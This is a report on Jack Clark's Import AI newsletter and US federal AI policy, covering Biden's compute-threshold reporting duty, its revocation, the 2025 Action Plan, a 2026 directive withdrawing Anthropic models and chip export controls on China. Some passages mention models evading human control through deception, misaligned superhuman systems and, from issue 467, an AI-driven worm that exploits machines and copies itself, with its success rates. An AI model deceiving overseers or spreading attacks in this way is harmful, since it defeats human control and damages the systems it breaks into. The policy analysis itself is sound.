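# Import AI on US federal AI policy: executive orders, chip export controls and preemption of state laws

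## Jack Clark, Import AI and the tools of federal AI policy

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has published it since 2016. Most of it deals with papers and benchmarks, but Clark also comments on US federal AI policy, particularly three of its tools: executive orders, export controls on AI chips, and federal laws that override state laws.

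Clark came to AI from journalism. According to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, he took a degree in English literature and creative writing, reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg, joined the AI company OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. At OpenAI he became policy director. He also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, from 2021 to 2024, according to his biography page, *About*, which still gives his old title, Head of Policy at Anthropic. For years he led the company's policy work while writing the newsletter. On 11 March 2026 he became its head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects and risks of AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported. Anthropic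 gave its public policy team to Sarah Heck, a former White House National Security Council official.

A typical issue has three to six items. Each summarises a piece of research (who did it, what they built, how well it worked) and ends with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives his opinion. Issues usually close with a short science fiction story and occasionally open with an essay. The audience has grown about tenfold. A biography published for a hearing by the US House of Representatives (2018) gave a figure of more than ten thousand readers. By 2022 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put it at more than 25,000, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from the United Nations telecommunications agency, now gives more than 100,000 a week.

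This format explains why the policy comment is so scattered. Clark starts from a paper and discusses policy only when the paper has some bearing on it. In *Import AI 482*, from November 2026, for example, he covers a benchmark for tuning software to run on Huawei's AI chips. He mentions export controls once to explain why Chinese researchers need Huawei chips, and once near the end, where he notes that such software could narrow the gap with Western chips. He doesn't say whether the controls are therefore a mistake or need tightening. Temperament plays a part too. In *Import AI 377*, Clark admits that he spends much of the newsletter confused or unsure in public about policy, partly in reaction to people in the field who sound surer than they should. Anyone who wants "the Import AI position" on a federal rule has to piece it together from remarks like these, and sometimes there are none.

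Clark's remarks elsewhere and the company's statements shouldn't be used to fill such gaps, because the speaker and the purpose differ. In the newsletter, Clark thinks aloud for subscribers. When he speaks before Congress or on the radio, as in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026), he does so as an Anthropic executive addressing people who may act on his answers. Anthropic also has its own positions. It lists export controls among its policy priorities, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes a new essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out five things that AI legislation should include. Clark didn't write that essay, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of his views in the newsletter.

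Clark's newsletter and speeches overlap. Most of *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) is based on a lecture at Oxford. In *Import AI 480*, Clark refers readers to a speech he gave at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on 17 October 2026. He had printed it in full in issue 477, remarking that such speeches draw heavily on the newsletter. Such text belongs to both the newsletter and the speeches, though he addressed it to bankers and ministers first.

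Clark has a financial interest in the policies he writes about, because they bind Anthropic or favour it. A duty to report on large training runs applies to Anthropic directly, while a ban on chip sales to China restricts chipmakers and Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lake cites a Forbes estimate that Clark was worth $23.3 billion at that day's close, nearly all of it in Anthropic stock. Clark and the other six founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the prospectus describes the pledge as revocable and not legally binding.

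Clark has been fairly open about this kind of problem. In *Thread by Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) wrote that a surprisingly large part of policy work at big technology companies is getting governments to look away from some area of technical progress. In issue 477 he calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. Simon Willison, a software developer who tends to discount grand statements from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy, takes Clark more seriously than most because of the newsletter's long record. That seems reasonable up to a point, but it is better to check Clark's premises than to infer his interest from his conclusions. If he supports a strict rule, critics can say that it keeps out smaller rivals, and if he opposes one, they can say that it would have cost Anthropic money.

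### The three tools

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Export controls are federal rules that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. In this report, those goods are mainly AI chips. Preemption is when federal law overrides state law.

| Tool | Who acts | Whom it binds | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
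| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | A later president's signature |
| Export control | The Commerce Department, under powers from Congress | Sellers of the listed goods, including some foreign firms | A new rule, or licences that let the sales through |
| Preemption | Usually Congress, by statute | State governments | Another act of Congress, or a court |

An executive order can bind private companies only where Congress has already given an agency power over them. A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order, but can direct the Justice Department to sue the state or direct agencies to attach conditions to federal money. The courts then decide how far those measures can go. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The AI Action Plan of 2025, a list of more than 90 recommended federal actions, has no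 legal force until an agency or Congress acts on it.

### Dates, 2022 to 2026

- **7 October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **17 October 2023:** The department tightens those limits.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **January 2025:** The department issues the "diffusion rule", which would ration AI chips among most of the world's countries.
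- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will drop the diffusion rule.
- **June 2025:** The department renames the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **23 July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan.
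- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **11 March 2026:** Clark moves from policy to public benefit at Anthropic.
- **Autumn 2026:** The administration and leading AI companies, Anthropic among them, announce voluntary commitments.
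- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading.

### Why Clark thinks AI policy is hard

In two essays, Clark set out a general view of what policy advocacy can achieve, and this view helps explain his remarks on particular rules.

The later one, "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", dates from April 2025. "Eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker whose morning already includes a land war in Europe, possible inflation and seventeen groups planning attacks. A worried young person with a PhD then arrives to explain that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone may die. Taken apart, the argument runs roughly like this:

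1. Learning about AI costs the policymaker scarce staff time, and the experts contradict one another. Some call the technology hype, some want no regulation, and some expect it to kill everyone.
2. Every available move is expensive. Export controls hurt a very large industry and add to tensions with other countries. New government bodies take people and money from other priorities. In talks over voluntary commitments the companies have more staff and better information. New laws use up political capital and invite years of attack.
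3. Success is nearly invisible, since it consists of averting or delaying a catastrophe that most people never expected.
4. So almost anything a policymaker does will look inadequate to someone who believes that AI could end the world, and will look excessive to many others.

The list doesn't include preemption, as it covers only things a government might do to restrain or understand AI. It doesn't include executive orders by name either, though a president can use one to set up a new body or start talks with companies.

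Clark's description of the drawbacks of acting is convincing. An admiring repost, *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, treats it as an explanation of why governments do so little about a danger that some experts think enormous. But it doesn't justify their inaction, and Clark says outright that he is not excusing policymakers. If the worried visitor is right, an angry chip industry and a bruising fight in Congress are minor compared with the danger. The case for acting depends on whether the visitor is right, which the essay leaves open.

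The second premise has a more awkward problem. Clark counts company behaviour among the policymaker's burdens, because firms fight a bill or support it while bending it to their advantage. But firms choose to do that, and Clark helps to run one of them, so his own industry could reduce part of the difficulty he describes.

The political risks also change over time. Amodei gives a different account of the same years. He says policymakers were hard to persuade mainly because AI's radical effects had not yet arrived and nobody knew what form they would take. If he is right, persuading them should get easier as the effects become visible, and there is some evidence that it has. In issue 475 Clark reported a poll of 2,498 Americans on the companies' voluntary commitments. Some 61% judged them "not enough", as did 53% of Trump voters. Clark called the gap between voters and Washington unstable.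 For an elected official in late 2026, doing little about AI may also be politically risky, a possibility the 2025 essay barely considers.

### The lessons of GPT-2

The earlier essay, "GPT2, Five Years On", opened issue 375 in June 2024. GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Clark worked there. OpenAI at first released only part of it, and warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. Clark found that every listed misuse had happened, but mostly later, with much better systems, and with less harm than OpenAI had feared. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was churning out low-grade text to make money online.

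Clark concludes from this that people who understand the technology can often predict what will happen, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He argues that a strict rule can't be justified without those details, so advocates should back a few measures that would be good in any future rather than design rules for one particular future. His preferred measure is for governments to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

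GPT-2's harms came late, but another harm could come early, and a government that waits for proof may then have no chance to correct itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, starts from this worry. Two issues later, Clark reported that MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes misaligned systems smarter than humans would kill everyone. He called the position coherent and praised its clarity. The two differ mainly on whether anyone would still be able to learn from a serious mistake. GPT-2 can't settle that, because its failures were all recoverable.

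Clark also argues in the essay that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as fast as AI does. GPT-2 cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019 and, by his rough arithmetic, about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall. His argument looks right for a model of fixed ability. It is weaker against rules aimed at the most capable systems of the day, which still need enormous numbers of chips. Such rules can delay the spread of a given ability for a few years, until it becomes cheap. Whether that delay justifies the rules is a separate question.

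Clark's argument most relevant to federal tools is that proposals built around risk tend to give a regulator a great deal of power, which governments rarely give back. "Policy is a ratchet", he writes, so whatever power people grant today becomes the minimum for the future. He therefore disagreed with several proposals of the time, including licences for AI developers, obstacles to large open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), new compliance bureaucracies, and a temporary worldwide halt to AI development. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thinks it discouraged the building of reactors.

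Federal AI policy soon supplied a counterexample to the idea that government powers are hard to reverse when Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order less than fifteen months after it was signed. A statute that sets up an agency may well outlast its purpose, but an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, and the Commerce Department can loosen a chip rule without asking Congress. Clark's warning therefore applies mainly to licensing laws and permanent regulators, and is a weak reason to oppose a reporting duty created by executive order. The same concern could also apply to companies that build very powerful systems, since they gather power too and voters cannot remove them.

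Clark's essay allowed that significant regulation might become necessary, at some cost to liberty and opportunity, if AI kept improving as its builders expected. By 2026 he thought it had, and his emphasis shifted. In *Import AI 456* he covered a proposal for "radical optionality", under which governments invest now in tools they might need in a later crisis. This is close to the 2024 advice. In issue 473 he goes further and compares US strategy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. At the IMF in October he called for "unusual and serious rules" for the technology and its makers, and for slow and deliberate development.

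This is a real change from Clark's position in 2024, though not quite a reversal. Pacing development is milder than halting it, and he still worries about clumsy intervention. In issue 473, he commented on a research agenda for slowing AI. He assumed that some kind of pacing will come, and hoped that people would work out in advance how to do it with "scalpels" and not "blunderbusses".

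## Executive orders and compute thresholds, from Biden to Trump

### The reporting duty in the Biden order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but one part imposed a duty on private companies. For the authority to do this, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law Congress passed during the Korean War that lets a president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence.

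Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Models counted even if they had safeguards. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. They didn't need permission to train or release a model.

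Nobody can observe how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department came up with better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines sat in one data centre and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to reach the general training threshold of 10^26 operations.

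*Import AI 347* (Clark, 2023), published a week after Biden signed the order, mentions it only in passing, alongside the G7 code of conduct and the British summit on AI safety. Clark mainly discusses a paper by a group of academics who wanted to go much further than Biden. They asked for audits during training, and perhaps for licences and a power to halt development. Clark thought many of their ideas sensible, but he read the burst of activity as a power struggle, in which established authorities want first to see a new rival and then, if it threatens them, to neutralise it. He added that AI policy would be simpler if more organisations could build frontier models, and he blamed governments for failing to fund basic research and supercomputers.

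This account of motives fits the reporting duty well, since the duty gave the government a way to see what a handful of companies were building. But it does little to show whether the duty was a good idea, because a government can be jealous of its power and still be right that it needs that information.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published a day earlier, welcomed new testing work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and a pilot scheme to give academics computing power. It called for more money for NIST and argued that shared tests would help smaller firms compete with large ones. It didn't mention the compute threshold or the duty to report, the part of the order most likely to bind Anthropic directly. The company and the newsletter agree on public computing, as expected given that Clark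 ran the company's policy work at the time.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Clark turned to the threshold in March 2024, in a separate post on his website titled *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* The European Union had by then settled on its own threshold of 10^25, and Clark wanted to know how much each amount of compute would cost.

He starts with the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip. Its data sheet lists a speed of nearly 4×10^15 operations a second, but doesn't mention that this figure assumes a shortcut training generally can't use, so he halves it to 2×10^15. Real training keeps a chip usefully busy perhaps 40% of the time, which leaves 8×10^14 operations a second, or 2.88×10^18 an hour. Dividing 10^26 operations by that hourly rate gives 34.7 million chip-hours. He prices each chip-hour at $2, then multiplies the total by 1.5 to allow for crashed training runs and broken clusters.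 He also does the calculation for the older A100, which many laboratories still owned.

| | H100, 10^26 | H100, 10^25 | A100, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 2×10^15 | 2×10^15 | 3.12×10^14 |
| Efficiency | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Chip-hours | 34.7 million | 3.47 million | about 150 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Cost | $69.4 million | $6.9 million | $119 million |
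| Cost with 1.5 margin | $104 million | $10.4 million | not given |

(In the middle column Clark's working has 1e26 where he means 1e25, but the result is right.)

Clark's arithmetic is correct, but his dollar figures depend on his assumption that the laboratory trains in an 8-bit number format. In the 16-bit format that many laboratories used, an H100 runs about half as fast, so the cost of 10^26 operations roughly doubles. The Biden order counted all operations equally, whatever their precision, so two companies could spend very different amounts and still fall on the same side of the threshold. Clark didn't calculate the cost of reaching the biology threshold of 10^23 operations. On his assumptions it is about $104,000, which a university department could afford.

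He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had expected, because very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French firm Mistral. He seems to have been right. The European Commission had at first named only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini as models above its threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 such models, from 12 developers.

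The American threshold had the opposite problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released model exceeded 10^26 operations until xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty could still apply before then, because it covered models that companies planned to train.

### Does compute measure danger?

A compute threshold makes sense if more compute makes models more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and officials can understand the test results companies send them.

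Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the idea in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to count, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it to some degree. It also tends to rise with capability. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms and most academics. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. They don't claim that it measures risk, and they would base the choice of precautions on evaluations of the model itself. The Biden order mostly fits that description, because crossing its threshold triggered reporting requirements rather than a ban.

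A fixed compute threshold becomes worse at catching the right models as algorithms improve, because the same abilities take less compute to reach. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate held steady, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 10^25 some 15 months later. After three years it would take about 5×10^23, which would cost roughly half a million dollars at Clark's 2024 prices.

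Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Most of those models would have fallen below Biden's threshold had it stayed in force unchanged. The threshold still matters because California wrote the same 10^26 figure into its 2025 law on frontier AI.

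A defender can answer that Biden never meant the threshold to be permanent. The order told the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly, and the department could have lowered the threshold. But a threshold low enough to catch every frontier model would also cover many small developers, and its main attraction was that it left them alone. In issue 478, Clark describes one such developer, Mirendil, a start-up where one researcher trained a respectable coding model in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute, including experiments. At Clark's 2024 prices, that would buy about 10^25 operations.

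Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A company can run the same model for longer, or run many copies at once. In issue 475, Clark reports an analysis by the researcher Toby Ord of four agents working together, with no change to the model's training. They used about twice as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as one agent to reach the same result, but could in theory reach it in half the time.

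The rule for clusters also had a gap, because it covered only machines in a single data centre. Clark reports in issue 480 that the start-up Core Automation has trained a model on 320 chips split between two sites about 9,000 miles apart, synchronising the sites every 50 steps. Biden's cluster threshold implied about 50,000 H100s, so the gap would matter only if the method worked at a far larger scale. Even then, the duty to report the model itself would remain.

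The link between capability and danger is looser still. In *Import AI 467*, Clark covers a prototype computer worm that uses an AI model to plan its attacks and runs that model on the machines it has broken into. The model, an open-weight release from 2025, is small enough to fit on a single A100. The worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those and copied itself in 88% of the successful break-ins, or about 37% for a complete attack. Custom tools helped it considerably, which shows that someone with a modest model and well-made software around it can do damage that a count of training operations would not predict.

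Some models are beyond the reach of a US reporting duty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, discusses Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose makers planned to release the weights. He writes that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that a government can pressure, and that models like this undo the assumption. In the same issue, he reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 suggestion that policy would be simpler with many more builders. More builders would weaken a few companies' control over information, but they would also give a regulator more to watch and fewer places to intervene.

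Clark warned in the 2024 post that governments would have to hire people who could interpret the results. Interpreting them has become harder as the models improve. In his IMF speech he described a test of 50 unpublished physics problems. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties in percentage terms, and flagged several of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked, found errors in their own calculations, and raised the score to 49 out of 50. Experts can eventually agree on the right answer to a physics problem, but a civil servant has a harder task in judging a company's report on whether its model could help make a pathogen.

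The threshold was a reasonable choice in 2023, when compute was the only thing anyone could measure in advance and the rule only required companies to report information. By late 2026 it looks poor even as a filter for deciding which models to examine. If most of a leading developer's new models fall below the threshold, the government needs some other reason to examine them.

### What the revocation ended

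Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the instruction to demand reports from developers and cluster owners. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. In a second order three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and asked for a new plan within 180 days.

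A fair amount survived, mainly because it didn't depend on the order. NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks remained available, and the pilot scheme for academic computing continued. So did the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST and which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American firms. CAISI kept the job of testing models, though the companies still had to agree to the terms.

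The pattern fits Clark's 2024 preferences fairly well, since he wanted governments to measure AI and distrusted heavier regulation. Its weakness is that when testing is voluntary, the tester sees only what companies choose to show it. The Biden order would have given the government a right to the information.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration's plan, published on 23 July 2025, had three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and check Chinese models for hidden flaws and political bias, but it set no compute threshold and no general reporting requirement for developers. It also proposed features that would reveal a chip's location, and tighter controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It told agencies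 to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding.

The plan keeps more of Biden's policy than its language suggests. Biden's 2023 order directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The plan calls for much the same requirement for institutions that receive federal research money.

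The AI Action Plan pleasantly surprised many people who follow AI policy. *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the reaction as almost universally positive, including from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The post supported most of the proposals and objected mainly to the rhetoric. One reader replied that the proposals were bad too, since only a few dealt with safety. The post's description of the reaction also leaves out a coalition of labour, consumer and civil rights groups that published a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

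Anthropic's response, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), welcomed the plan's positions on infrastructure, government use of AI and the role of CAISI. It called for a national standard requiring developers to publish how they test and secure their models. It also criticised the administration for allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and opposed blocking state laws while the federal government had nothing to replace them with.

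Clark commented most bluntly on the general approach a year later, in issue 473, when he reviewed a study by the research organisation RAND. One of RAND's seven possible strategies, "acceleration", treats restraints on AI as more dangerous than AI itself and relies on markets and quick iteration to produce safety along the way. Clark thought this mostly described US strategy, which he compared to a car with no money spent on its brakes. That would be too harsh a verdict on the text of the 2025 plan, which recommends testing, biosecurity screening and research into how models work, though it doesn't require developers to do anything before releasing a model.

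### June 2026: a voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. In a notice on its website, Anthropic described an "export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5". Customers regained access on 1 July.

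Here the department used rules meant for sales abroad to take a product off the market, something the Biden order never authorised. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen the government pull a rival's best models will hesitate to decline a voluntary test.

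Across issues 458 to 467 of Import AI, which run through that summer, Clark mentions the order and the directive in only one sentence, in issue 465. He was discussing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Laboratories would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the law could make this compulsory once the tests had been shown to work. Clark called the proposal "reassuringly specific" and wrote that it resembled a norm that had already emerged from Trump's order and from the processes that government and industry worked out after "the Anthropic export controls saga". He described Anthropic's own proposals as "somewhat toothier".

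Clark doesn't say whether the directive was justified, or what it was like to have the government withdraw his own company's products. His silence is awkward because he had opposed licences for AI developers in 2024, and the directive was a cruder form of licensing. An ordinary licensing law at least tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal. The tone of issue 465 suggests that Clark may have come to think outside testing is worth having even when the government imposes it this way, but he doesn't make that argument.

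Two issues later he covered a statement by about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, and to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Clark called statements like this an "essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem. The monitoring remains hard to judge from outside. In early November, officials were still declining to explain how the testing framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Biden's threshold was crude, but any developer could read it and calculate whether a model exceeded it.

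## Chip export controls toward China

The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers for almost four years to keep advanced AI chips out of China before it used them against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The China policy comes up often in Clark's newsletter because many of the papers he covers come from Chinese laboratories that are short of chips.

### The 2022 rules and the H800

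On 7 October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2022), restricted advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that officials would apply a "presumption of denial" to Chinese orders, meaning they would normally refuse a licence.

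The second test made sense because laboratories train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia kept the speed of its H100, slowed the connection between chips, and sold the result in China as the H800. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, the department realised its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it.

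According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the 2023 revision dropped the connection test. Officials instead calculated a chip's "total processing performance", roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. A further test, "performance density", divided the score by the chip's area. It applied the licence requirement to some chips scoring as low as 1,600, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to match a banned one, Export Compliance Daily reported.

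Nvidia then designed the H20. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance, which gives the H20 a score of about 2,400. The chip was also large enough to pass the density test. It had a lot of fast memory, which matters greatly for running trained models but which neither test measured.

Clark covered the original rules soon after their release, in *Import AI 307* (25 October 2022), with three sentences that mostly recommended an analysis by Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS. Clark summarised the measures as designed to destroy China's chip industry, called them "a huge deal", and told readers to be prepared for a Chinese response. One came in 2023, when Beijing began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Clark's forecast was fairly safe, since it didn't specify when China would respond or how.

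### Four premises

The case for the controls depends on four claims:

1. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and will go on needing it.
2. China can't make comparable chips in the volume it wants.
3. The United States can enforce the rules well enough to keep foreign chips scarce in China.
4. The lead gained is worth the cost.

### Does frontier AI need so many chips?

Import AI's clearest support for the first premise is in issue 393 (2024), which quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the world's best: twice as much because their model design and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. The newsletter concluded that compute was the only thing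 still separating Chinese laboratories from Western ones.

Liang's numbers don't quite support this. A fourfold difference in the compute needed for the same result is a gap in know-how, which either extra chips or better ideas could make up for.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and that broadly matched OpenAI's o1. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 397*, was most struck by the paper's report that DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples, mostly questions with R1's reasoning and answers, to turn ordinary models such as Meta's Llama into reasoning models. Anyone hoping to control AI would therefore have to guard the outputs of reasoning models as well as compute and electricity. Since R1's weights were already public, Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot" and, in his headline, that AI proliferation was now guaranteed.

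He was right about how a published ability spreads. But he doesn't mention chip export controls in the issue, and his argument against them is weaker than it seems. Copying an ability with little compute helps everyone follow, but it is little evidence of who will reach the next one first. The recipe also needs a strong base model and a strong reasoning model to copy from, and someone had to use a lot of compute to build both. DeepSeek's converted models also compared best with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller model.

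That was the question his colleague Dario Amodei took up a few days later. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that R1 made the controls more important:

- The cost of reaching a given ability falls by perhaps four times a year. Companies spend the savings on better models, so their demand for chips keeps rising.
- DeepSeek's base model, V3, came close to American models seven to ten months older. It was cheaper by about as much as the trend would predict.
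- DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. That was within a factor of two or three of the big American laboratories.
- AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. Only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them.

Amodei expected that if China got the chips, there would be two AI powers and China might pull ahead militarily. Without the chips going to China, he expected the United States and its allies to have a lead that might last, because AI systems can help build better ones.

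Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that engineers who can't buy more chips learn to use the ones they have more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. It also argued that China will have both the hardware and the efficient methods when it eventually makes its own leading chips, and that the United States would do better to invest at home and regulate lightly.

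A week later, RAND replied that efficiency gains happen anyway. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction. Scarce compute may encourage clever tricks, but it also allows fewer experiments to find them. DeepSeek had also not yet felt the full effect of the controls, since it bought 10,000 A100s before they began and trained V3 on H800s.

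The last point seems decisive about DeepSeek itself, because a laboratory that trained on a chip nearly as good as the banned one is a poor test of a ban. RAND's other argument is that if scarcity helped, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This is weaker, because the Brookings argument requires only that some engineers respond to scarcity, and money and chips don't guarantee success either. In *Import AI 417* (2025), Clark noted with surprise that Mistral, which had raised more than $1 billion and could buy Nvidia's best chips, had released a reasoning model in June 2025 that still trailed R1. It scored 64.9 to R1's 70 on a mathematics competition.

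DeepSeek's publication of its methods poses a further problem for Brookings's argument, because American laboratories can use them too, on far more chips. A technique helps China catch up only if its rivals can't copy it or don't need it. The techniques most likely to meet that condition are those that work on Chinese hardware.

### Huawei's chips

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, covered Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. He judged the model good but not world-leading. Two months later, in issue 417, he described CloudMatrix, a Huawei computer that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, running DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's software. He called it "a fully decoupled stack" and congratulated the engineers, but noted that the chips were most likely made outside China.

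Huawei said that CloudMatrix beat published results for the H100, but it was comparing the text produced per unit of theoretical computing power. That measures how well software uses a chip rather than how powerful the chip is. Huawei's figures imply that each 910C can perform roughly 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about three quarters as many as an H100, which Nvidia had announced three years earlier.

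Production volume is the bigger obstacle. RAND reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei in violation of the controls. At home, Huawei has had to rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In a study of the earlier 910B, CSET found that Huawei switched on fewer of the chip's processing cores than in the previous generation, probably because too many were faulty or because SMIC had too little capacity. In January 2026 FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, told a House committee that the inability to produce chips at scale was still China's central bottleneck. Its opponents argue that China is catching up so fast that America may as well sell it the chips.

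Two later issues cover ways to get more out of each Huawei chip. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, covered HiFloat4, a Huawei format that stores each number in four bits. Shorter numbers let a chip calculate faster and use less memory, but rounding makes the model slightly worse. On three models with up to 30 billion parameters, Huawei's format raised the training error by about 1%, compared with 1.5% for a Western rival. Clark asked whether export controls had pushed Huawei into this work, and answered "Perhaps". His caution is right, because Western companies are also developing 4-bit formats even though export controls don't limit their supply of chips.

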